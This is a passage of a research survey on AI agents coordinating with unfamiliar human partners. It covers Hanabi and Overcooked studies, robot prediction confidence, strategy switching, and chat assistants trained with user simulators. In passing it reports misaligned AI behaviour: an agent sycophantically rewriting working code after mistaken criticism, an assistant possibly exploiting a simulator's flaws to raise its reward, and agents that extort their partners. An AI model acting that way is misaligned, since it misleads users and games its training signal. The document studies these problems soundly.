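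In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) use Hanabi to test how well an agent can learn to coordinate with people from a small set of recorded games. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, but released only 3,079 of them. They used all the games to train human proxies, which other researchers can play with online but can't download.

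Even this much data was not enough for plain cloning. When three-player clones played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in two thirds to three quarters of games. The researchers therefore trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. The resulting proxies almost never scored zero. In two-player games, the proxies' top-ranked move matched the recorded person's move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less than before the extra training.

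The table shows how several agents scored with the two-player proxies.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone of all the games | About 100,000 | 22.6 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 |
| Best response to a clone of the released games | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 |
| Clone of the released games | 1,858 | 2.1 |

Off-belief learning starts with an agent that takes every hint literally. It then trains a series of agents, each interpreting past moves as if the previous agent had made them. This method beat the best agent trained on the released games, but not the one trained on the full collection. A designer with fewer than 2,000 games might therefore do better without them, at least with the methods tested.

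The top-ranked agent had an advantage it wouldn't have with unfamiliar partners, because its training partner and its test partners learned from the same games. Dizdarević and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the proxies by having people play with them.

### What cloning loses

Average scores can't show which human habits a clone has kept. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure this in Hanabi by calculating the probability that each played card is a mistake, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If players make fewer mistakes than these probabilities predict, they are probably getting extra information from conventions.

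One of these conventions is the finesse, in which a player gives a hint about one card to get their partner to play a different one. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays in recorded human games that fit this pattern. Taken literally, the hints left a 70% chance of a mistake, but the players made one only 6% of the time.

They then trained a clone on 1,700 of the games released for the Hanabi challenge. It kept the most common convention, which is to play a new card as soon as the partner hints its colour. Its failure rate on these plays was 60 percentage points below the literal prediction. When the colour hint was about a different card, people's failure rate was 61 points below the literal prediction, but the clone's was no lower. Plays of this second kind make up 1% to 3% of human play, so the clone had few examples to learn from.

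The test may exaggerate the loss. The clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so Fukushima and Puphal paired it with an off-belief agent, which rarely uses the finesse. Some of the clone's mistakes may have come from treating moves as signals when its partner was not using them that way. A second clone, trained on the off-belief agent's games, kept most of that agent's conventions, but it was tested with the agent it had learned from.

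If the loss is real, an agent could score well with a human proxy and still fail to understand a finesse played by a person. The proxies in the Hanabi challenge learned from over 50 times as many games, so they may have kept more of the rare conventions.

### Who the recordings leave out

The main argument for human data is that agents can't work out some habits from the task. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Agents that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not speak English. The self-play agent's result in their tournament supports the argument.

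The people in the recordings are rarely a fair sample. Carroll and colleagues discarded pairs who scored less than one person could alone, which probably removed many hesitant beginners from their prior. Every two-player game released for the Hanabi challenge scored at least 13, and the average was 23.4, compared with 18.5 in a broader sample from the same website. The players also share conventions that their community publishes and teaches. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that these conventions are a large collection of techniques that players combine in different ways. That gives the data some variety, but the data still leave out people who have only read the rules.

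The recorded players also had other people as partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) argues that agents trained on such games probably miss what happens when a person loses trust in a partner and changes strategy or stops trying. For example, a person may give up on teamwork and cook alone if an agent keeps blocking their path, and an agent can't learn this from two people who worked well together.

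Tests with live people are inconclusive. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi agents trained with human data did better with unfamiliar human partners than experts with over 500 hours of experience did. The agents tended to do better than the experts with less skilled partners, while the experts did better with each other. So human data doesn't have to limit an agent to expert partners, although the groups were small.

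The evidence from Overcooked conflicts. Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play did better with people than an agent trained with a clone of human players. Liang and colleagues found the opposite in both of their kitchens. In Multi-strategy Counter, the clone-trained agent scored 85 points and Fictitious Co-Play scored 34. The tomatoes in that kitchen may explain part of the gap, since they allow more strategies for an artificial population to miss. The human study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't resolve the conflict, because none of its six kinds of agent had trained with human data.

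Human data has often worked best as a correction to a broader prior. The top agents in the Diplomacy tournament and in Liang and colleagues' study both combined human data with artificial play. But the combination isn't reliable. In the Hanabi challenge, self-play with a penalty for departing from a clone trained on the released games scored 12.8 with the two-player proxies, while the best response to a clone scored 19.4.

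Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people playing with the current agent, retraining the clone on those games, and repeating. This would capture how people react to an agent. But each retrained agent behaves differently, so people may react to it in ways that the latest recordings don't contain.

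## Detecting and correcting a wrong prior during interaction

When a person fits none of an agent's types, the agent can still adapt during the interaction, but it first has to detect the mismatch. Its posterior won't show the mismatch, because a posterior only ranks the types the agent already has.

In the earlier guessing game, type L partners choose goal A 80% of the time, type R partners choose it 20% of the time, and the agent expects type L in nine cases out of ten. Suppose the agent meets the person who chooses A 55% of the time, and they pick A in 11 of the first 20 rounds. The agent is now 99.3% sure that its partner is type L, but a type L partner would pick A 11 times or fewer in just under 1% of 20-round games.

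### Testing whether the best type fits

Counting actions is enough here because type L's action probabilities never change. Most types' probabilities change during the game, so Albrecht and colleagues developed a more general test in *Belief and Truth*.

After each round, the agent draws an imaginary action using the probabilities that the type it is testing gave for that round. These actions form an imaginary sequence alongside the partner's real one. The agent scores how well each sequence fits the type and averages the difference between the scores over the rounds so far. It then does the same with 50 more imaginary sequences to learn how large the difference tends to be when the type is correct. It fits a bell curve, which may be lopsided, to these differences and rejects the type if the curve's height at the difference found for the partner's real sequence is less than 1% of its peak.

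The researchers used three scores. The first divides the probability of the action the partner took by the probability of the type's most likely action. For type L, each A scores 1 and each B scores 0.25, so a real type L partner averages 0.85 and the person in the example averages 0.66. The second compares how probable the partner's actions were under the type with how probable the type's own actions typically are. The third compares how often the partner chose each action overall with how often the type predicted it. An agent can apply the test to a single type or to its whole list of types, weighted by the posterior.

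In the first experiment, the partners followed random probabilities and ignored the agent. Albrecht and colleagues simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, half with the correct type and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision in close to 100% of rounds, whether the partner had 2, 10 or 20 actions. The third score did very badly on its own, because random probabilities even out over time, so any two such partners eventually look alike. Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% changed the results by only a few percentage points. These figures are averages over rounds, so they don't show how often a correct type fails the test at least once, which matters if a single failure makes the agent change its plan.

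The test was less reliable with partners who react to the agent. In the 78 games from the study of priors, it was generally accurate when the type was correct, but its results were mixed when the type was wrong. The test uses only what the partner does in response to the agent's play. For example, until the agent departs from the agreed sequence, a trigger behaves just like a partner who never retaliates. Detection improved when the agent acted at random, because it then saw more of the partner's possible reactions. Detection remained fairly poor for the neural-network partners, some of which differed only very slightly from the type under test.

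A meta-trained agent has no list of types to test. But if it includes a network that predicts its partner's actions, as MeLIBA does, a designer could test those predictions in the same way.

### Lowering confidence in the model

An agent can rely less on its model of a person instead of rejecting it outright. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) do this with a small drone that shares a room with someone walking. The drone predicts the person's steps with the Boltzmann model described earlier.

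In that model, a high β usually means the person rarely makes errors. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as a measure of how well the drone's model explains the person's behavior. The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every step.

In one example, the drone's model includes the person's destination but not the coffee spilled on the floor. When the person walks around the spill, low values of β become more likely and the predictions spread over a wider area. The drone accepts only paths with a collision risk of at most 1%, so it gives the person more room, but wide predictions can leave it with few or no acceptable paths. Older observations gradually lose weight, so confidence in the model can recover. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the same principle to learned predictors, such as those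 for traffic, by widening their forecasts when confidence is low.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea from predicting where people will go to inferring what they want. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's list of possible preferences includes none about height above the table. With a fixed β, the robot would treat the push as evidence for one of the preferences on its list. If it also infers β, it can conclude that none of them explains the push well.

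This method can mistake an unfamiliar preference for a familiar one expressed clumsily. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often when the robot considers a wider range of preferences, since almost any single corrective push will then fit one of them. The robot may need many more corrections to detect that none of the preferences it considers fits them all.

### Updating the representation of a person

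Low confidence makes a robot more careful, but the robot still doesn't know how to help the person. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with PALM, one of the methods in the RIGID comparison described earlier, which keeps learning how to represent people while it works with them.

An encoder network reads the last four timesteps and summarises the person in four numbers, called z. A decoder network uses z to predict the person's next movement. Training minimises:

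loss = (predicted movement − actual movement)² + c × D(encoder's estimate of z, standard bell curve)

As in GAMMA, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and c sets its weight. Here the divergence keeps the representations of similar people close together. The robot's policy receives z and the robot's observations. It trains alongside the other two networks, partly by imitating expert robots that have access to each simulated person's needs.

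PALM predicts movements because the robot can still observe them after training. In a simulation, the designer knows where a person's itch is and can calculate the reward. With a real person, the robot can't see the itch, so it doesn't know how much reward it is earning. RILI, the method by Parekh and Losey described earlier, learns its representation by predicting rewards, and a related method called LILI predicts both rewards and observations. Without the rewards, neither can calculate its full training loss. But every movement the person makes shows PALM how wrong its last prediction was, so it can continue to reduce the same loss:

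new weights = old weights − δ × gradient of the loss

The gradient measures how the loss would change with each weight, and δ sets the step size. The robot first works with the new person for 2,500 timesteps, or 150 seconds. After that, He and colleagues take one to five gradient steps and keep the version with the lowest loss. The updates change the encoder and decoder but not the policy, so PALM can recognise a new person more accurately but can't learn an entirely new way of helping.

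He and colleagues tested PALM on two main tasks, each time leaving part of the range of human behaviour out of training. In the reaching task, the robot has to push a simulated person to a target that only the person knows. When the robot makes contact, the person pushes back at a right angle to the target's direction, which reveals the target. The 36 simulated people used in training had targets in three quarters of the circle, and the 12 used in testing had targets in the remaining quarter.

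The other task was to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers divided the arm into four equal regions and held one out for testing. They ran three versions: one with itches along a line, one with itches anywhere on the arm, and one in which people also differed in how much effort they made to move. In the table, "new people" are those whose itches were in the held-out region, and the scores are relative to those of a robot that knows the hidden information.

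| Task | PALM, training people | PALM, new people | PALM, new people, after updating | Ordinary recurrent network, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Itch along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Itch anywhere, varied effort | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

PALM did better with new people than the ordinary recurrent network even before updating. The updates added only 0.01 to 0.05. In the reaching task, they recovered about a seventh of the performance PALM lost with new people. With three training runs per method, most of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

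The benefit of predicting movements also varied by task. Without the prediction loss, the same network scored 0.30 in the reaching task, well below PALM's 0.38 before updating. With itches along a line, it scored 0.50, slightly above PALM's 0.48.

The reaching task shows how the representation can extend to new people. In a plot of z, the people seen in training formed a ring with a gap, arranged by the direction of their targets. PALM placed the new people partly in the gap, and updating filled in more of it. The methods that predict rewards produced no such ring, perhaps because a low reward shows that something is wrong but not what the person is doing differently.

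All the people in these tests were simulated, and the new ones differed from the training group in an orderly way. A person who hesitates or gives up may not fall neatly between the people in that group. He et al. also expect PALM to fail with someone who deliberately works against it, because it has no safe fallback policy.

### Switching between learned strategies

PALM needs two and a half minutes of data before it updates, and a person may change strategy sooner. TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), keeps its weights fixed after training and switches between strategies it has already learned.

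The method starts from 500 to 700 recorded games between artificial partners. An encoder compresses 50 timesteps of a partner's play into eight numbers, and a decoder uses them to predict the partner's next 50 actions. A clustering program then groups these summaries by similar strategy, choosing the number of groups that separates them best, which was 11 in one kitchen. The agent trains with partners generated from one group at a time. Unlike an agent trained with GAMMA, it receives the group's label, so it can learn a different response to each strategy.

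With a new partner, the agent has no label and must infer one. It starts with equal weights on all the strategies. After each action by the partner, it updates them in two steps:

1. interim weight ∝ old weight × P(partner's action | strategy)<sup>η</sup>
2. new weight = (1 − α) × interim weight + α ÷ K

K is the number of strategies, and the interim weights add up to one. If η were 1 and α were 0, the update would be Bayes' rule. TALENTS sets η to 0.2, which makes it react less to any single action. The second step comes from an algorithm called fixed share. TALENTS sets α to 0.4, so with 11 strategies no weight can fall below 3.6%, and a strategy that fitted badly for the first half of a game can recover quickly. The agent plays its response to the strategy with the highest weight.

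A single recurrent agent could in principle learn to do all this by itself. But Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues found that such an agent can settle on one compromise strategy for all its partners (*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026). In their 16-round guessing game, when there were few training partners, a single agent did about as well as a method that chooses between specialist policies, but it fell behind as the number of partners grew.

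The TALENTS experiments used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. Halfway through a 2,400-timestep game, the partner was replaced with one with different preferences. A version of TALENTS without the second step did not adjust its beliefs to the new partner and scored lower in the second half of the game.

In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens (Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination). They played one game with TALENTS, one with an agent trained with GAMMA, and one with an ordinary best response to the training population. The researchers slowed all three agents to human speed. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent. People also rated TALENTS higher than the best-response agent on trust and on how smoothly the team worked.

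The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks, so the comparison of scores appears to rest on about 86 people. No one played with the version of TALENTS without the second step, so the study shows that the whole method works well with people, but not how much of its advantage comes from switching during a game. In games with artificial partners, TALENTS scored highest in three of four kitchens, but the best-response agent did better in Forced Coordination.

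Over a long game, fixed share's average prediction error is mathematically guaranteed to approach that of the best sequence of strategies chosen in hindsight, provided the partner doesn't switch too often. The paper concludes that with a completely new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than its response to the closest familiar strategy. But the guarantee covers only predictions, and the agent may still respond wrongly when it relies on the strategy that best predicts a person's actions. The paper also acknowledges that TALENTS generalises only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data. As with Bayesian updating, the agent settles on the closest type it has, even if the fit is poor.

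### Falling back, asking and probing

If no known strategy fits, the agent can act in a way that depends less on who its partner is. Albrecht and colleagues suggest a "maximin" strategy, which gives the best result available if everyone else does their worst. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) points out that this leads to extremely conservative play, and instead assumes that an opponent behaves rationally with a chosen probability and might do anything the rest of the time.

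Planning for the worst possible partner makes even less sense in a cooperative cooking game, where that partner would block the way to the pot. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* instead trains the agent against the most difficult prior over a set of partners. In cooking games, this made agents more robust than self-play, fictitious play or standard best-response training. Such an agent will probably do worse with common partners than one whose prior favors them, and its training prior still covers only the partners in the set.

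A cautious agent also loses points when it raises a false alarm. Suppose the agent in the guessing game can take a safe option worth 0.6 points a round. It tests its partner once, after 20 rounds, and takes the safe option from then on if the partner has chosen A 11 times or fewer. With the person who chooses A 55% of the time, the agent switches in 59% of games and gains 0.05 points a round by doing so. With a real type L partner, it switches in only 1% of games but loses 0.2 points a round. If these are the only two kinds of partner, the test raises the agent's average score only if at least one partner in 16 is the kind who chooses A 55% of the time.

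In some settings, the safest action is not to start. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses recorded interactions to check candidate policies against safety limits. If none satisfies the limits with the required confidence, it returns "NO SOLUTION", which leaves the task undone. The check also depends on who appears in the recordings. If they include no hesitant beginners, for example, the algorithm may approve a policy that is unsafe with such people.

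An agent can also ask for more information. A robot that can't explain a person's push, for example, could request another demonstration, though this takes up the person's time. The question has to allow for answers the agent hasn't thought of. If Bobu and colleagues' robot offered its user a choice between the preferences it already knows, none of the options would be right. Bobu and colleagues leave open how a robot should ask for more varied input and tell people what it has learned.

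When talking isn't possible, an agent can probe by taking an action mainly to see how its partner reacts. *NestRL* (2026) reports that agents learned to do this in a cooking task without explicit instruction. An agent would pick up one ingredient and hold it while watching its partner. When the partner couldn't use that ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable recipe in 61% of episodes, and the team succeeded only in those episodes. Other agents in the study learned to put off irreversible actions until their partner had shown which recipe it was making.

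In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) measured how probing a partner affects an agent's reward. Their training population includes partners with one fixed convention and partners that can follow several, but not all, so an agent has to probe whether its partner can switch to a more valuable convention. In a 20-round matching game with a partner fixed on the least valuable convention, the agent probed for three to six rounds, while most other agents settled within one to three. Across three tasks in which some conventions were worth more than others, probing reduced reward by up to 5% with fixed partners and increased it by 10% to 50% with adaptable ones.

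Waiting can do more harm than probing. In one task, where two players build an object with a series of tools, agents trained by other methods often got stuck, each waiting for the other to commit. But no people took part in the study. Unlike the programs in the study, a person may take a deliberately wrong action for a mistake and lose confidence in the agent.

### How quickly to update

An agent that updates readily recovers faster from a wrong prior, but it also reacts more to chance and is easier to mislead. Suppose the partner in the guessing game behaves like type L for 50 rounds, choosing A 40 times and B ten times, and then switches to type R. An agent using Bayes' rule and the 90-to-10 prior then needs to see 32 more Bs than As before it changes its choice, which takes about 53 rounds.

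Adding the second step of the TALENTS update with an α of 0.01 shortens this to six or seven rounds, and the agent rarely makes a mistake with partners who stay the same. With an α of 0.4, a single B is enough. But the agent then copies its partner's last choice, so with an unchanging type L partner it scores 0.68 points a round instead of 0.8. TALENTS can use such a high α partly because its low η makes each action count for less. The best setting depends on how often partners change, so the designer has to make another assumption about people.

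Fast updating also gives others more influence over the agent. The agents that learned to extort their partners, described earlier, succeeded because those partners adapted to whatever behavior they encountered. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a similar danger in games such as poker. An opponent may play cautiously at first and become aggressive once the other player has adjusted. The early caution may also be due to chance, such as a run of bad cards. In either case, a player who fully commits to the first impression can lose heavily.

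People seem to manage this balance better than current AI systems. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compared people with language models and computer-using agents in a coordination game with five types of partner. Only the people consistently improved with all five types as the game went on.

Language model agents face the same trade-off when a user objects to their work. According to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), mistaken criticism can lead an agent to rewrite working code. In one example, a user complained without naming a case where the code failed, and the agent's rewrite broke three tests. But telling the agent to stand firm can make it ignore real defects. The paper proposes that the agent record what it has checked, and what is still uncertain, before it reads the user's next message.

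## Chat assistants trained against simulated users

Developers increasingly train chat assistants with user simulators, which are language models that write the user's side of a conversation. The simplest simulator is an ordinary chatbot instructed to play a person who wants something.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. A program draws an intent, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. The simulator is given the intent and writes messages to match, while the assistant sees only the conversation. After up to five exchanges, two other language models, which are also given the intent, score the assistant's help from 0 to 10. Training then raises the average score over many such conversations.

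The assistant is therefore in the same position as an agent that meets a new cook in every episode. The conversation serves as its memory. Its score is an average over sampled users, so the best policy again follows Bayes' rule, with the distribution of training users as the prior. A user's type is an intent together with the simulator's way of pursuing it, so a new simulator changes the prior even if the intents stay the same.

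Suppose half of the simulated users who ask for a wedding speech are best men and the other half are parents of the bride. A speech for the wrong person earns nothing. A speech for the right person earns 1 point, or 0.9 if the assistant first asks who will speak, because asking takes up a turn. If simulated users always answer, asking earns 0.9 and guessing earns an average of 0.5, so the assistant learns to ask. But if only half of real users answer and the rest leave, asking earns an average of 0.45 and the assistant should have guessed. If 95% of the simulated users are best men, writing a best man's speech without asking earns an average of 0.95, so the assistant learns to do that for everyone.

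The comparison with game-playing agents is weaker in one respect, because a chat assistant has assumptions about users before it trains with simulated ones. It starts as a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and usually from people's ratings of its replies, whereas an agent that starts with random weights learns what to expect of partners only by training with them. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training added about 100,000 simulated conversations, with a small penalty for departing from the original model. This kind of training revises an existing prior, so a designer can't predict the result from the simulated users alone. But if several copies of one assistant train with different simulators, any consistent differences between the copies must come from the simulators.

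### Four simulators and 283 people

Suh and colleagues ran this comparison with a small assistant, a version of the open model Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The intents came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The main comparison used four simulators, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- **Basic role-play** uses a prompt that tells the model to act as a user, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.
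- **Role-play with real openings** takes the first message from a WildChat user and leaves the rest to the role-playing model.
- **Role-play with personas** also starts from a real message, but draws a description of the user for each conversation. Some of these users are impatient, some type carelessly, and some ask for things the assistant can't know or do.
- **The fine-tuned simulator** also starts from a real message. It learned to predict what users wrote next in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

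The persona version comes closest to HBA's list of types, because someone wrote the descriptions and gave each the same probability.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant's help. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with basic role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the role-play-trained assistant. Participants often described its writing as personal and natural, and they often described the role-play-trained assistant's writing as thorough but stiff.

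Role-play training raised the assistant's score with its own simulated users, but people noticed no overall improvement. Self-play agents have a similar problem with partners they did not train with.

The human study does not show which difference between the simulators mattered. Basic role-play invents every user message, while the fine-tuned simulator starts from a real first message. An automated test on WildBench separates the effect of the first message from that of the later ones. WildBench has 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users, each with a checklist of about 11 things a good reply should do. The table shows how many checklist items each assistant satisfied and how often it beat the original assistant.

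| Simulator used in training | Simulator's parameters | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 14 billion | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play, real openings | 14 billion | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play, personas | 14 billion | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Role-play, personas, newer model | 14 billion | 57.5% | 60.0% |
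| Role-play, personas, newer model | 32 billion | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 7 billion | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 14 billion | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 32 billion | 64.8% | 75.0% |

Real openings added 3 percentage points to the checklist score, and replacing the role-played follow-ups with fine-tuned ones added another 4.9. Personas contributed little. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with them won 51% of the time against the one trained with real openings alone, which is within the margin of error. The personas vary how impatient or careless a user is, but the same role-playing model still generates the user's behavior.

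Larger simulators produced better assistants mainly when the researchers had fine-tuned the simulators. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without writing more like a person. Fine-tuning gives the extra capacity a better target, and the larger fine-tuned simulators predicted real users' messages more accurately. The improvement in the assistants came mostly from the step to 32 billion parameters, since those trained with the two smaller fine-tuned simulators were about equally good.

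WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator, because its requests come from the same collection of conversations the simulator was trained on. The people in the study were a separate group, so their preferences are stronger evidence.

### Testing assistants with other simulators

Suh and colleagues also ran the equivalent of cross-play, pairing each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. One of these was a fifth simulator, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT, that none of the assistants had trained with. The table shows the judges' average scores, from 0 to 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others.

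| Simulator used in the test | Original assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
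| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with a basic role-play simulator scored almost as well as the best assistant when tested with that simulator, but 9.8 points below the best when tested with the unfamiliar fine-tuned simulator. Testing it only with the simulator it had trained with, as earlier studies of this kind did, would have missed this gap.

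The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator did well in every row, so its training prepared it for role-played users too. This may be because the fine-tuned simulator produces a wider range of behaviour, including much of what the role-playing models do. It also withholds information and writes ambiguously, which role-played users rarely do.

The gap between the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with role-play and real openings also grew with conversation length, but only when the fine-tuned simulator played the user. Both assistants scored lower in longer conversations with that simulator, but the score of the one trained with role-play fell faster. When the role-playing model played the user, the gap stayed about the same at every length.

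An agent with a suitable prior should benefit from more evidence about its partner. Here, each unfamiliar message seems to have taken the role-play-trained assistant further from the conversations it had practised. But some of the decline could come from harder conversations lasting longer, since the comparison groups conversations by total length and users may keep going because they are dissatisfied. The human study shows a similar pattern, with the win rate of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator tending to rise over the turns, though results for single turns are noisy.

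### How far the result extends

The assistants were small, and all the conversations were in English. People tested the assistants only on writing tasks, where the simulator seems to matter most. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and was not statistically significant in mathematics or coding. The human study also left out the assistants trained with real openings or personas, so nobody knows whether people would prefer them to the original. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant of each size per simulator, and their margins of error don't include chance differences between training runs.

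A fine-tuned simulator can also become less realistic as the assistant improves. It learned how people responded to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and a newly trained assistant may write replies those people never saw. The assistant could then learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones, or collecting new conversations with each improved assistant, as Carroll and colleagues proposed for Overcooked.

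A follow-up, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller benefit with different models. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators, starting every conversation from a real message. The untrained assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench's checklist items. Training with a role-playing simulator raised this to 39.8%, and training with a fine-tuned one raised it to 40.6%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on realistic follow-up messages. The study didn't test the assistants with people, so it doesn't show whether users would notice any of these gains.

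The same study tried simulators that privately rate each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5 before writing the next message. An assistant trained on these ratings instead of a separate judge's satisfied 41.4% of the items, and its training took less than half the computation. Such a simulator supplies assumptions about what pleases people as well as how they write. In conversations that real users had rated, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of only 0.38 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size.

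### Answering, hedging or asking

Many of an assistant's assumptions show when a request leaves something out. For example, a user might ask whether their outfit suits tonight's event without describing the outfit or the event. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) lists the main ways a chatbot can respond: answer directly, hedge by covering many possibilities, ask up to three questions, ask a longer list of questions, or refuse. The paper calls a chatbot's default mix of these strategies its "conversational prior".

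The term describes the chatbot's own replies, not the users it expects, though the two are related. In the wedding example, guessing is the best reply if nearly everyone is a best man, or if people rarely answer questions. A chatbot that always guesses acts as if one of these were true.

Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 requests from a public collection and found that over 23% lacked essential information. GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, usually answered directly no matter how much was missing.

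They suspect that the habit comes from how companies fine-tune chatbots on human ratings. The raters usually judge one reply at a time, before a question can lead to a better answer. If the wedding assistant is scored after its first reply, asking scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5, so it learns never to ask, even if every user would answer. The agents that Lange and Sprekeler trained on short episodes failed to explore for a similar reason. Raters' preferences may also differ from users'. For example, raters may prefer long replies, which users then have to read.

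Herlihy and colleagues tested whether asking for clarification helps by simulating users who wanted a film that met up to four conditions but mentioned only some of them. A chatbot that started with a question recommended nothing in its first reply. When the request was very vague, though, its later recommendations met more of the conditions than those of a chatbot that answered or hedged straight away.

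The researchers then tried to correct GPT-4's default through prompting alone. Instructing it to consider whether it had enough information had little effect. When they gave it a more specific instruction, to ask about important missing details and otherwise answer, GPT-4 asked questions, often more than three, when requests were vague and mostly answered directly when requests were complete. This prompt also improved its recommendations for vague requests.

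Their second method chooses a prompt based on past conversations:

chosen strategy = the strategy with the highest Q(conversation, strategy)

Q is the expected usefulness of the whole conversation if the chatbot starts with a given strategy. The program estimates Q by finding the five most similar earlier requests and averaging how well each strategy worked for them. This method did slightly better than the fixed prompt.

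The simulated users always answered questions truthfully, and the outcome of the wedding example depends on that assumption. An assistant with a fixed prompt can't detect that real users are less patient than simulated ones. The method based on past conversations could, but only if those conversations come from similar users.

### Do newer models ask?

Later models kept much of GPT-4's habit. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. More than half were ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role that different actresses took in three films. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it, and none asked for clarification in more than about 5% of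 cases. The models knew somewhat less than the first result suggests, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous.

More recent agents have different defaults. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents long tasks with missing details and lets them question a simulated user. A judging model flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. Gemini models tended instead to ask too little, which the judge flagged in 31% of the trials in which they asked anything.

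Asking clarifying questions more often isn't enough if the model uses the answers poorly. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states of open-weight models to detect when a conversation still lacked necessary information. Acting on this signal worked almost as well as acting on the correct labels. But neither the signal nor a prompt-based alternative reliably solved the problem, and most of the remaining gap came from how the models used clarifications.

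Training can improve the questions an assistant asks, even when the users are simulated. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started with detailed descriptions of photographs. They removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter model, earned a reward equal to the share of missing details it recovered.

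Training raised that share from 28% to 78% on new requests. When the assistant couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training. So training improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses about what people leave out.

The improvement carried over to 76 people who tried to recreate a photograph with the assistant's help. With the trained assistant, their images matched the photographs more closely, although they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9. Its questions were longer, but each round took less time.

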